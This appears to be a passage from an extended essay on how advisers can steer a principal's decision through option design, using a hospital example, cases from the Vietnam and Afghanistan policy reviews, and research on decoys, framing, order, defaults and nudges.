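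In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?*, Friend, Karlin and Schulman (2020) objected to presenting throwaway options at all. The three former officials, who had helped to prepare such decisions, wrote that these options typically get much less attention and planning than the preferred one. A principal who chooses a throwaway therefore gets a plan that nobody has fully thought through. The officials added that the practice assumes decision-makers know which options are not serious, and that sometimes they don't.

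### Can the principal tell a weakened rival from a poor one?

When the director reads that the staffing plan is worth 4, she may not be able to tell from the text whether the adviser weakened it or it is the best plan anyone could write. She would have to know what a better plan looks like, and she hired an adviser because she didn't know that. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) models a principal in this position.

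A thin or careless write-up doesn't prove that an adviser is trying to weaken an option, because honest advisers also often stop studying a plan that looks unpromising. A long list of drawbacks is just as hard to interpret. Iran Times (2022) reports from Esper's memoir that in 2019 Trump wanted the harshest response to an Iranian attack on a Saudi oil complex. Esper, who opposed it, and Milley talked him through how many more troops it would need, and Trump backed off. They may have been weakening an option they disliked, or giving the president facts he needed. He could have learned more by asking for an equally detailed account of the option they preferred, but he would still have needed someone who could check the figures.

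Experts disagree about whether bad estimates are deliberate. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies, in which 80 per cent thought that investment proposals overstated future revenue. Of these officers, 37 per cent thought the overstatement was intentional and 36 per cent blamed inexperience. The survey covered proposals that were made to look better, not rivals that were made to look worse, but intent is just as hard to judge in both cases. The director loses 3 whether her adviser misleads her deliberately or through incompetence, but she would need a different remedy for each.

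She can still make some use of her suspicion. Suppose she thinks the best possible staffing plan is equally likely to be worth 8 or 4, and her adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be steering her. An honest adviser shows her the best plan, while one who is steering always shows her a plan worth 4. She sees a plan worth 4 in three of the four equally likely combinations, and a plan worth 8 exists in one of those three. So when she sees a plan worth 4, she should put the chance of a better one at one in three. Finding it would gain her 3 over the booking system, so it is worth paying up to 1 for a second expert who would be sure to find it if it existed.

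She can use this calculation to decide when to look further, but not to identify the better plan. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) gives a more general form of this limit. When only the agent knows which projects are available, no rule for approving proposals can guarantee that the principal gets the best of them.

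## What happens when every option contains the same item?

The hospital adviser can also get his booking system bought by putting it into every plan in his paper, without hiding or spoiling the staffing plan.

| Plan | Worth to the director |
|---|---|
| Hire staff and buy the system | 7 |
| Extend hours and buy the system | 5 |
| Buy the system | 5 |
| Do nothing (the fallback) | 3 |

The director picks the first plan. Hiring staff without the system would have been worth 8 to her, so she loses 1. She lost 3 when the adviser left the staffing plan out or weakened it. The adviser does equally well in all three cases.

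She really does choose between more staff and longer hours, but the hospital buys the system whichever plan she picks. She can avoid the purchase only by rejecting the whole paper, which would leave her with 3 instead of 7. She would then be giving up 4 to avoid a loss of 1.

### Why her choice reveals nothing about the item

Let *c* be the net cost to the director of adding the shared item *s* to another plan. If she compares two plans *x* and *y* that both include it, she finds that

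*u(x + s)* − *u(y + s)* = [*u(x)* − *c*] − [*u(y)* − *c*] = *u(x)* − *u(y)*.

Every plan includes the system, so its effect on her cancels out when she compares them. She prefers more staff to longer hours by 2 whether the system leaves her worse off by 1, worse off by 3, or better off. The adviser can truthfully tell the board that she chose a plan that includes the system, but her choice is no evidence that she wanted it.

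The cost matters only when she compares a plan with the fallback. Suppose the supplier raises the price, so that every plan with the system is worth *k* less to her. The system on its own is worth 5 − *k*, and she refuses it once *k* is above 2. With the staffing plan, it is worth 7 − *k*, and she accepts the pair until *k* reaches 4. A good staffing plan therefore lets the adviser get her to accept a system that she would refuse on its own.

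This removes his reason to do poor work on the staffing plan. He now wants the plan to be as good as possible, because the director will accept a more expensive item if it comes with a better plan, so a director who looks for signs of careless work won't find any.

She may not notice the loss afterwards either. Waiting times fall, as she asked, and her plan is better than most of the alternatives. If her estimates of a plan's worth are usually off by 2, a shortfall of 1 is too small for her to see in the results. A minimum standard wouldn't prevent the loss either. A rule against plans worth less than 6 would exclude the system if it were proposed alone, but it would allow this plan. Small losses can also add up. If the adviser built four such items into the staffing plan, each reducing its value to her by 1, the plan would be worth 4 to her and she would still prefer it to doing nothing.

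Sometimes every sensible plan needs the same item, so a shared item isn't proof of steering. For example, any plan to add an operating theatre will include anaesthetic equipment. The director would learn more by asking for a version of the best plan without the system and checking whether that version is worse.

### Free choices that don't affect the outcome

In a magic technique called equivoque, or the magician's choice, a spectator makes several free choices that all lead to the same card. In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn report what they describe as the first scientific tests of the technique.

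The experimenter lays four cards face down in a row and wants the participant to end up with the third. She asks the participant to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, she takes away the other two, and if it isn't, she takes away the two the participant touched. She then asks the participant to touch one of the remaining two, and removes whichever card isn't the third. The trick depends on "touch", which leaves open whether a touched card will be kept or discarded.

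In the first experiment, 101 people rated how free they had felt when choosing which cards to touch, and the average was 80 out of 100. They rated the impact of their choices on the card they ended up with at 53 on average, although their choices had no impact on it. None of them said they had understood the trick. In the second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row. Their sense of freedom fell with repetition, but their sense of impact didn't.

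The third experiment used holiday destinations, about which people have real preferences, and had a comparison group. Of the 84 participants, some went through the usual procedure and ended up with Paris. The experimenter told the others at the start that they would get Paris, then had them touch the slips of paper anyway. People in the first group rated their impact on the outcome at 62, compared with 44 in the second.

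The other figures call for caution because people who had just heard that the outcome was fixed still gave themselves 44 out of 100. A rating of 53 in the card experiments therefore doesn't mean that the trick produced all 53 points. The comparison suggests that it added about 18. Forgetting may explain part of the rating of 44, since 11 of the 44 people in the comparison group no longer remembered the announcement when they answered. The high ratings for freedom are also less surprising given that participants really were free to touch any card they liked.

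The director resembles these participants because her choices about staff and opening hours are real but have no effect on whether the hospital buys the system. But she can read in the adviser's paper that every plan includes the system, whereas the magician never tells the participants that the card is fixed. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that having choices can leave people feeling responsible for an outcome they didn't control, but they don't show that people would overlook an item printed in front of them.

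Pailhès and colleagues also expected people to like Paris more if they believed they had chosen it, but found no such effect. People rated Paris at 68 after the trick and at 72 when the experimenter had openly assigned it to them. This result gives little reason to think the director would come to like the booking system just because she had picked a plan that included it.

### When one option leaves the item out

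Suppose the director insists on at least one plan without the system. The adviser adds one to the three plans that include the system, and the director finds all four equally good. How likely is she to choose a plan with the system?

The number of plans on each side matters only when her choice is partly a matter of chance, either because the options are tied, as here, or because she is unsure of their worth. Theorists' two main ways of describing such choices give different answers.

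The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option *x* has a strength *v(x)*, and that the chance of choosing it from a menu *M* is its share of the total strength:

*P(x)* = *v(x)* / Σ *v(y)*, summed over all *y* in *M*.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states the rule in an equivalent form, in which the odds between two options never depend on what else is on the menu. If four plans are equally strong, each has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. Three of them include the system, so the hospital buys it 75 per cent of the time. If the adviser wrote nine plans with the system and one without, the figure would be 90 per cent. He could bring it as close to 100 per cent as he liked by adding more plans that include the system, even if they were no better than the others.

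The director might instead decide first whether she wants the system. If she is undecided, the chance that she chooses it is 50 per cent, however many versions he writes.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960 with an example about records, which *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells. Suppose someone choosing between a Debussy recording and a Beethoven recording takes the Debussy three times in five. Now add a second recording of the same Beethoven piece, which he likes exactly as much as the first. Luce's rule keeps the odds of Debussy against each Beethoven recording at 3 to 2, so the chance of Debussy falls to 3/(3 + 2 + 2), or three in seven, and the chance that he takes one of the Beethoven recordings rises to four in seven. Debreu thought this implausible. If people did choose this way, an agent could make the less likely option the more likely one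 just by adding near-duplicates of it.

Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects avoids this result. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) describes each option in the theory as a set of weighted aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left, or picks at random if the remaining options all have the same aspects. An aspect that every option has can't eliminate anything, so it doesn't affect the choice. If all the adviser's plans include the system, the system plays no part in her choice, just as its cost cancelled in the comparison above.

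With one plan that leaves the system out, the result depends on how much the other three differ. Give the system a weight of 1, and give each of the three plans that include it one further aspect of its own, with weight *w*. The fourth plan has aspects of its own with a total weight of 1 + *w*, which makes it an even match for any one of the others. The chance that the hospital buys the system is then

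(1 + 3*w*) / (2 + 4*w*).

| Weight of what is distinctive in each plan (*w*) | Chance that the hospital buys the system |
|---|---|
| 0 (three copies of one plan) | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 72% |

As *w* grows, the chance approaches 75 per cent, the figure given by Luce's rule. The adviser therefore gains nothing from exact copies, but he gains from plans that all include the system and otherwise have little in common. Hiring staff, extending hours and buying the system alone are different enough that he has a good chance of coming close to 75 per cent.

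Most of the evidence contradicts Luce's rule when options resemble each other. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note that experiments have found systematic violations of the rule, and that the best known is the one Debreu anticipated. According to Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions*, Tversky found that elimination by aspects predicted choices better when people compared gambles or college applicants, which have several features, as hospital plans do, than when they only had to judge numbers of dots.

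An AI system that chooses from a list may follow either pattern, depending on its design. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each label on a list. They took 547 texts for which the model had given substantial probability to both the right label and a wrong one, and added a paraphrase of the wrong label. Luce's rule predicted that the total probability on wrong labels would rise from 34 per cent to about 51 per cent, but it rose only to 36 per cent. A second model, which scored each label separately before comparing them, came much closer to Luce's prediction. The paper is a preprint from a small company, and its texts had correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about choices between plans.

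### Sorting the same options under different headings

The adviser might also influence the result by how he groups the plans. In models of nested choice, a person first picks a group and then an option within it. Suppose the four plans are hiring staff, hiring staff with the system, extending hours with the system, and the system alone, and that the director is equally likely to pick any group and then any plan within it.

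| How the paper arranges the four plans | Chance that the hospital buys the system |
|---|---|
| One list | 75% |
| Two headings, with and without the system | 50% |
| Three headings, for staffing, opening hours and technology | 83% |

Under the three headings, the only plan without the system shares the staffing heading with a plan that includes the system. Its chance of being chosen is therefore half of one in three, or one in six. The three headings would look natural in a paper about waiting times, and the adviser wouldn't need to explain them.

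These figures assume that the director adopts the adviser's headings, but she may group the plans her own way. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) infers a person's groups from their choices, by looking at which existing options lose most when a new one appears. The theory doesn't imply that a heading could change those groups. The fault-tree experiment gives some reason to think it could, because the branches on the page shaped people's estimates, but only an experiment with real options would show how far headings move choices.

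### The Vietnam review of November 1964

The best-documented case in government of every option containing the same item comes from the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. In autumn 1964, South Vietnam was losing the war, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide what to do.

Officials began with a fairly wide range of ideas. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, George Ball, the under secretary of state, circulated a memorandum in early October with four options, one of which was to work for a political settlement. Later that month William Bundy, the assistant secretary for the Far East, wrote a 42-page paper with five:

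- continue present policies indefinitely
- maintain systematic military pressure on North Vietnam
- continue present programmes, but tolerate negotiations among the Vietnamese themselves
- continue present programmes, but take the initiative in negotiating
- continue present programmes, add actions that would make a threat of force believable, and then negotiate

Three of the five options involved no new military pressure on the North. Bundy said the paper contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of.

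After Viet Cong guerrillas shelled an American airbase on 1 November, Johnson appointed a working group under Bundy and asked it for alternatives and recommendations. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, the Pentagon Papers volume covering these weeks, follows the three options through the group's drafts.

| Option | As the group first conceived it | By the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks, and resist negotiations | The same, plus low-level pressure on the North |
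| B | Steadily heavier pressure on the North, with negotiations at some point while the bombing continued | Pressure at a faster and less flexible pace, with negotiations in effect dropped |
| C | Milder pressure and a declared willingness to negotiate | Stronger pressure and a tougher negotiating position, much like the first version of B |

Robert Johnson, a member of the group, objected that the new Option C was little different from B. By the time the paper reached the president's senior advisers, all three options included pressure on the North and set negotiating terms so unrealistic that they ruled out talks in the short run.

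The group had briefly considered two more modest courses. One was to put a low ceiling on US personnel in South Vietnam and build up a stronger base elsewhere, possibly in Thailand. The other was to bomb for a limited time as a last effort and then seek a compromise. The group developed neither idea and hardly discussed withdrawal. Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, insisted that there was no alternative to holding South Vietnam, and the group played down the more limited aims in its final paper.

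On 1 December President Johnson approved a first phase of slightly increased operations. He also agreed in principle to a second phase, a slowly escalating air campaign against the North, but made it depend on reforms by the South Vietnamese government. He could decide how fast and how far to go, but every option he was given included pressure on the North. He started the second phase in February 1965, although the reforms hadn't happened.

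The shared item was not obviously necessary. The intelligence specialists who advised the group first reported that the Communists' strength in South Vietnam was basically local, and that bombing the North was very unlikely to break its leaders' will. The group softened this assessment after Mustin objected. In January Bundy himself claimed only that the pressures had "some faint hope" of improving the situation and would leave the United States better placed to defend Thailand.

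*Military Pressures Against NVN* attributes the narrow choice to advisers who compromised until they reached a proposal that all of them could accept. It doesn't support the idea that someone who wanted to bomb the North had rigged the paper. The advisers had different reasons for accepting the proposal. The military wanted to cut supply routes and destroy the North's capacity to support the insurgency. Most civilian officials hoped to pressure the North's government into a settlement, and Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, wanted to raise morale in the South. An item that each faction wants for its own reasons can end up in every option without anyone planning it. The history concludes that the decision owed as much to the lack of alternative proposals as to any compelling argument for the strikes.

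According to the history, the White House also probably gave the group some guidance. If so, the president helped narrow the menu from which he then chose. The evidence on motives is thin, however, because the history relies mainly on documents. It lists preconceptions among influential members and a shortage of practical alternatives as other possible causes, without saying which was responsible. It also says that some members may have made Option B harsh to put higher officials off it, which would make B a weakened rival on a menu whose options already shared an item.

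### Obama's objection in 2009

A principal may notice the shared item, as President Obama did in his review of the war in Afghanistan. *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward, 2010) reports that he had spent two months asking for a range of options and felt that his advisers were steering him toward one outcome. He wanted choices that would limit American involvement.

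Outside the Beltway's *Woodward* quotes the article's account of a meeting on 11 November 2009. "You have given me one option," Obama told his military leaders. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that they had tried to present a range. There were four options on paper, but everyone had agreed that two weren't close to feasible, and the other two were variations on sending 40,000 more troops. Obama had identified the 40,000 troops as the shared item by asking what the feasible options had in common. The person who decides can do this without knowing what is missing.

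Vice President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, had worked out a different option, with 20,000 troops and a narrower mission. When Mullen learned of it, he told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." But this plan also sent more troops, so it would have offered Obama a smaller increase, and he still would have had no option without one.

ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* reported that the original troop request listed three options: no more troops, 40,000 more, or far more than that. The request called the first a "high risk option". ABC News relied on a single unnamed source, and its version conflicts with the earlier account, in which the smallest option was 10,000 to 11,000 troops. If ABC's version is right, a troop increase wasn't part of every option, and Obama's complaint was that the alternatives weren't serious.

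Obama eventually dictated his own option, a six-page "terms sheet" to limit American involvement, according to *Bob Woodward Drops Afghan Bombshell* (2010), which reposts a Washington Post report on Woodward's book. He still sent 30,000 troops, three-quarters of what the military had asked for. He may have done so partly because rejecting the military's advice outright looked politically risky. Small Wars Journal's *Book review* (2010) quotes Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, saying that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it. In the setter model's terms, Obama had a bad fallback, and noticing the shared item did not improve it.

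The military leaders may not have been steering the president. Mullen later explained that he "didn't see any other path", and the Outside the Beltway post suggests that the commanders honestly believed the only alternative was a humiliating withdrawal. If so, they put more troops into every serious option because they thought each one needed them, and they meant "high risk" as a sincere warning. But an officer who only wanted to put the president off an option could also have called it "high risk".

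## How far do decoys, order, wording and defaults move a choice?

An officer who labels an option "high risk" changes only how it looks to the principal. Psychologists have studied, mostly in shoppers and students, how much such changes in presentation affect choices. Some of their best-known results have held up poorly.

### Adding an option that nobody wants

Suppose the hospital director can't decide between hiring staff and buying the booking system. She judges each plan by how much it shortens the wait and what it costs. The adviser then adds a second booking system that is worse than the first.

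| Plan | Cut in waiting time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff | 14 days | $700,000 |
| Buy the system | 8 days | $400,000 |
| Buy the inferior system | 6 days | $400,000 |

The inferior system costs the same as the adviser's favourite and achieves less, so it is clearly worse. It isn't clearly worse than hiring staff, because it is cheaper. Psychologists call the favourite the target, the staffing plan the competitor and the inferior system the decoy. The attraction effect occurs when adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the target.

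Most theories of choice rule the effect out. They include a condition called regularity, which says that adding options can't raise the share of an option that was already there. If menu *B* contains everything on menu *A* and more, then for every *x* on *A*

*P(x* from *A)* ≥ *P(x* from *B)*.

Luce's rule and elimination by aspects make different predictions about near-duplicates, but both imply regularity, which means that adding an option can reduce the share of people who choose an existing option but can't increase it.

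Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that people break this condition. They asked 153 business students to choose among options in six kinds of product, including cars, beers and restaurants, with two attributes for each option. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 favoured the cheaper beer. Across all products, a decoy raised the share of the option it favoured, the target, by about 9 percentage points on average, and the target gained in 18 of 24 comparisons. Only about 2 per cent of choices went to the decoy.

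Decoys gained the target 13 points when they fell short of it on its weaker attribute, as the inferior booking system does, but only 4 when they fell short on its stronger attribute. The first kind may work partly by stretching the scale. A gap of 20 quality points between two beers may look smaller once a third beer widens the range to 30. This can't be the whole explanation, because a decoy with a rating of 30 stretched the scale further and worked no better. The decoy may also just give people an easy comparison that favors the target.

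### Why the decoy often fails

The attraction effect became popular in marketing courses. Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* opens with a decoy that raised one option's share among his business students from 32 to 84 per cent. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, could not reproduce that result, and after 38 studies they doubted that the effect had much practical importance.

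Frederick and colleagues noticed that nearly all the experiments that found an attraction effect described every option by two numbers, whereas shoppers usually see or taste the product. In 19 studies with options people could see or taste, including photographs of hotel rooms and real jelly beans, they found no attraction effect. Sometimes the decoy seemed to make the option it was meant to promote less popular. People who tasted cherry and grape drinks chose grape 53 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent of the time when they were also offered a watered-down grape drink. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

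In another study they kept the options the same and changed only the format. People chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of $507. When people read the chances as numbers, the decoy doubled the share who chose the riskier gamble from 14 to 28 per cent. When they saw the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 24 to 26 per cent. With the decoy present, the riskier gamble was about equally popular in both formats, and a second study with different gambles had the same pattern. Without the decoy, the riskier gamble was already more popular on the wheel, so the format may have changed more than people's response to the decoy.

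Frederick and colleagues repeated an older experiment that gave both verbal descriptions and numerical ratings, and they found the attraction effect again. The effect disappeared when they removed the ratings and kept the descriptions, which is the more important result for an adviser who writes policy papers. Separately, Yang and Lynn reported in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) that 91 attempts across 23 product classes produced only 11 reliable effects. Verbal descriptions and pictures both shrank the effect substantially.

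Five earlier studies had found the effect with more natural options, two of them by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. In one of their experiments, people chose between six dollars and a nice pen. According to *Deviations of rational choice*, 36 per cent took the pen, and the share rose to 46 per cent when a plain pen was also available. Frederick and colleagues tried to replicate all five studies and failed each time.

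Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same journal that they had designed the original experiment to test an assumption of choice theory, and they objected to how the critics had built some of their menus. They argued that a decoy shouldn't be expected to work on people who already firmly prefer one of the two main options, or who don't notice that the target beats the decoy. This is a fair defence of the theory, but they concede much of the practical point, because an adviser can't rely on a decoy that fails with both of these groups.

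### What the larger tests found

The best evidence since then comes from a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the researchers collect their data, so a null result can't stop publication. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 2,293 Americans choose among six kinds of consumer goods online. They presented the options as numbers or bar graphs, in two layouts and in every possible order, which made 24 formats for menus with a decoy.

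The target beat the competitor in all 24 cases, and the difference was statistically reliable in 23. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor, a 60 to 40 split. Each main option was the target in turn, so moving the decoy from one to the other would shift an option's share by about 20 percentage points.

The effect was weaker when the options were shown in graphs rather than numbers. It was also weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy, presumably because people then compared those two less. It was strongest when the decoy came first, the target next and the competitor last. The effect was reliable in 20 of the 24 formats with two products from an earlier study that had found very strong effects, but in only 11 with three new products.

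Hasan and colleagues' results therefore answer the objection that the attraction effect hardly exists, but they leave open whether it needs quantities. A bar graph shows quantities without digits, since its reader can see which bar is longer. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes attributes that people can perceive as magnitudes, such as the volumes of two bottles, from attributes such as colour, which don't fall on a scale of more and less. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, which used simple shapes, supports a related condition. It reports a robust effect when the decoy was worse than the target overall but not worse than the competitor, and no effect without that asymmetry.

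Averages also hide differences between people. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 participants chose the target 52 per cent of the time on average, barely more than chance. Only seven differed reliably from an even split, and two of those favoured the competitor. An agent facing a single principal doesn't know whether a decoy will help or backfire.

Decoys can influence choices even when people spend large sums of their own money. Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner studied an online diamond retailer in 2020. Buyers compare diamonds by price and standard grades, and a shop often lists one that is plainly worse value than another, so the worse one can act as a decoy. Wu and Cosguner estimated that buyers noticed this only 11 to 25 per cent of the time. When they did, the better diamond was roughly two to three times as likely to sell.

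An adviser could try to create similar conditions by adding a table to his paper that rates each plan out of ten for speed, cost and risk. The table would give the director the numbers that decoys seem to depend on, but it might also weaken the decoy, because she could add up the scores. Hasan and colleagues suggest something similar about their new products, which had both attributes on the same ten-point scale.

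### Putting the favourite in the middle

A decoy needs to be worse than the target, but an agent can also add an option that is only more extreme, as in the "Option C" papers, in the hope that the target gains from being the middle option. Simonson named this the compromise effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). He argued that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason they could give for their choice, and that "it avoids both extremes" is an easy one to give.

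In a later experiment, Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between cameras. When the choice was between a $170 model and a $240 model, people split evenly. When it also included a $470 model, 57 per cent chose the middle camera, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share choosing the $240 model rose from 50 to 72 per cent.

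In 2016 Nico Neumann, Ulf Böckenholt and Ashish Sinha published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, of this aversion to extremes. They found that the middle option tended to gain, but how much it gained varied a good deal with how researchers had built the menus. The effect also needs a scale on which the reader can see a middle, such as troop numbers, so it doesn't apply to a choice between hiring staff, extending hours and buying software.

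In Simonson's 1989 experiments, students who expected to justify their choices to others showed stronger attraction and compromise effects, so responsibility for a decision may not protect against these effects. A director who must defend her decision to a board may prefer the plan that is easiest to defend. However, officials who have seen many three-option papers may recognize the form, as they did with Bruce Riedel's Afghanistan review. A principal may also take the extreme option, as in the Soleimani case.

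### Describing the same option as a gain or a loss

In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous demonstration of how wording affects choice. They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. Under one, 200 people would be saved. Under the other, there was a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72 per cent chose the certain programme.

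Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme. Most people preferred certainty when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but chose the gamble when they were described as deaths.

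This result has replicated well, though with a smaller effect. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between the two wordings, compared with about 1.1 in the original. The disease problem is also an unusually strong case. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 studies on the wording of risky choices put the average effect at about 0.3. Some researchers think part of the effect arises because "200 people will be saved" is ambiguous, and people can reasonably read it as at least 200.

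Expertise doesn't remove the effect of wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky gave doctors, patients and students figures on surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term prospects, but some patients die during the operation. Of the doctors shown the percentage of patients who survived, 84 per cent chose surgery, compared with 50 per cent of those shown the percentage who died. The choice was hypothetical, but the subject was close to the doctors' daily work, and they could have converted one set of figures into the other by subtraction.

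An adviser who prefers the safe plan can describe each plan by the patients it would help, and one who prefers the risky plan can describe each by the patients it would leave waiting.

### What comes first

Order matters most when people don't read everything. The National Bureau of Economic Research emails economists a weekly list of new working papers, and for years the order was essentially arbitrary. Daniel Feenberg, Ina Ganguli, Patrick Gaulé and Jonathan Gruber found in 2017 that the paper at the top got about 30 per cent more views, downloads and citations. These readers were specialists, but they were deciding what to read, and few would have gone through the whole list with equal care.

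Elections show a smaller effect on a final choice. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant studied local elections in California, where a lottery sets the order of names on the ballot, and found that candidates listed first won 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect. Voters often know little about candidates for a school board, unlike a director who reads three plans closely, and neither study gives much reason to think that she would choose the first plan because it was first. If an appendix held thirty plans, the adviser could have more influence by choosing which one comes first.

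### What happens if nobody chooses

If the hospital's booking contract renews itself every January, renewal is the default, and the director has to act to stop it. An agent that can set the default in effect chooses the fallback, which Oregon's school superintendents couldn't do.

In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, while leaving them free to opt out. 86 per cent of these employees participated, compared with 49 per cent of those hired shortly before, who had to sign up. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect varied widely, and a few studies found no effect or the reverse. Defaults had a larger effect when people took them as a recommendation or felt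 that they already had what the default gave them.

Defaults work on professionals too. A health system in Pennsylvania changed its prescribing software so that doctors got the generic version of a drug unless they ticked a box for the brand. Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75 to 98 per cent. Most doctors probably had no strong objection to generics, so this is better evidence about habit and the effort of an extra click than about decisions doctors care about.

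In 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested defaults on a weightier choice by giving seriously ill patients a form on which to state their wishes for care near the end of life. When the form preselected comfort as the goal, 77 per cent of patients chose it, compared with 61 per cent when nothing was preselected and 43 per cent when longer life was. The study had only 132 patients, who were new to this decision, but it shows that a default can change a high-stakes choice.

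### The dispute over the average nudge

Defaults, order and wording are all nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias. Journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect, so the average published effect is too high.

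Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias and estimated an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The table compares these averages with the figures for defaults and the disease problem. Its last column gives a rough conversion for an option that half of people would choose anyway.

| Influence | Average effect in standard deviations | Share of an option that starts at 50% |
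|---|---|---|
| Defaults, published studies | 0.68 | 75% |
| Wording of the disease problem, Many Labs | 0.6 | 73% |
| All nudges, published studies | 0.43 | 67% |
| All nudges, corrected for publication bias | 0.04 | 52% |

The corrected average is a poor guide to any single method. In a comment on the same meta-analysis, Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues stressed that the effects differed too much for one number to describe them. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an effect of giving people information or reminders, but the evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a decision, which include defaults. The figure of 0.68 for defaults is an average of mostly published studies, so the true one is probably lower. The Many Labs figure is more reliable because the project published whatever it found.

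Selective publication affects government trials less. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. The academic trials increased the targeted behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the government trials by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults from the comparison. Most of the government trials changed letters and emails, which resemble an adviser's options paper less than a default does.

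### When an expert decides and much is at stake

The hospital director differs from the people in most of these experiments. Participants in the study by Hasan and colleagues earned 50 cents for about seven minutes and knew they would not receive the laptop or apartment they chose. They compared options on two attributes and had no reason to prefer either option beforehand. The director has days to decide, colleagues to ask and her own views about staffing. Huber, Payne and Puto expected decoys to fail when people have a firm preference, among other conditions. Describing the options in prose also removes the numbers that make dominance easy to see. A decoy is therefore unlikely to sway her.

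Adding an option can change what doctors choose, though not always in the way an adviser would want. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family doctors about a patient with a painful hip who was due to see a surgeon. When there was one drug left to try, 53 per cent referred him without prescribing it. When there were two, 72 per cent referred him without prescribing either. The second drug was a sensible option, not a decoy, but more doctors chose no drug when it was added, which also breaks regularity. Choosing between the two drugs was apparently hard enough that more doctors avoided it. An adviser who wants his booking system chosen could exploit this by offering it alongside two staffing plans that are hard to tell apart, which would make the booking system the simple choice.

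Of the methods in this section, an agent could rely most on a default, provided that something happens if the principal does nothing. Many high-stakes decisions instead require the principal to act, as when a president has to order a strike or a director has to sign a purchase. The agent can sometimes create a default by writing that work will begin on Monday unless the principal objects. Wording is the next most reliable method, since it affected doctors judging a medical question presented in words and figures, though nobody has shown an effect of that size on real decisions that experts discuss with colleagues. Placing an option in the middle may help when the options lie on one scale. Order is useful mainly for putting some options where a busy reader won't get to them.

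All of these methods work best on close decisions. The director values hiring staff at 8 and the booking system alone at 5. If she sees that difference clearly, moving the system to the top of the page won't change her choice. If she is unsure, and a decoy makes her 10 percentage points more likely to choose the system over the staff, she loses 0.3 on average, compared with 3 when the adviser leaves the staffing plan out. An adviser whose favourite is nearly as good as its rival may find a 10-point shift useful, but one whose favourite is clearly worse will usually need to change which options are offered.

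## Can a principal who knows the agent's motives protect itself?

Suppose the hospital director knows that her adviser cares only about getting the booking system bought. She can try to infer what he has left out of his paper, or she can announce in advance which proposals she will approve. Inference is a weak defence because his paper may look the same whether he hid a plan or never found it. Announcing a rule can prevent much of her loss, but only if she is prepared to reject some plans she would rather accept.

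### What can she infer from a missing option?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why hiding bad news can be pointless. Suppose a booking system is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to a hospital. The supplier knows which, but the hospital thinks each value is equally likely. The supplier can prove the value with a test report, which it can't forge, or stay silent. The hospital pays whatever it expects the system to be worth.

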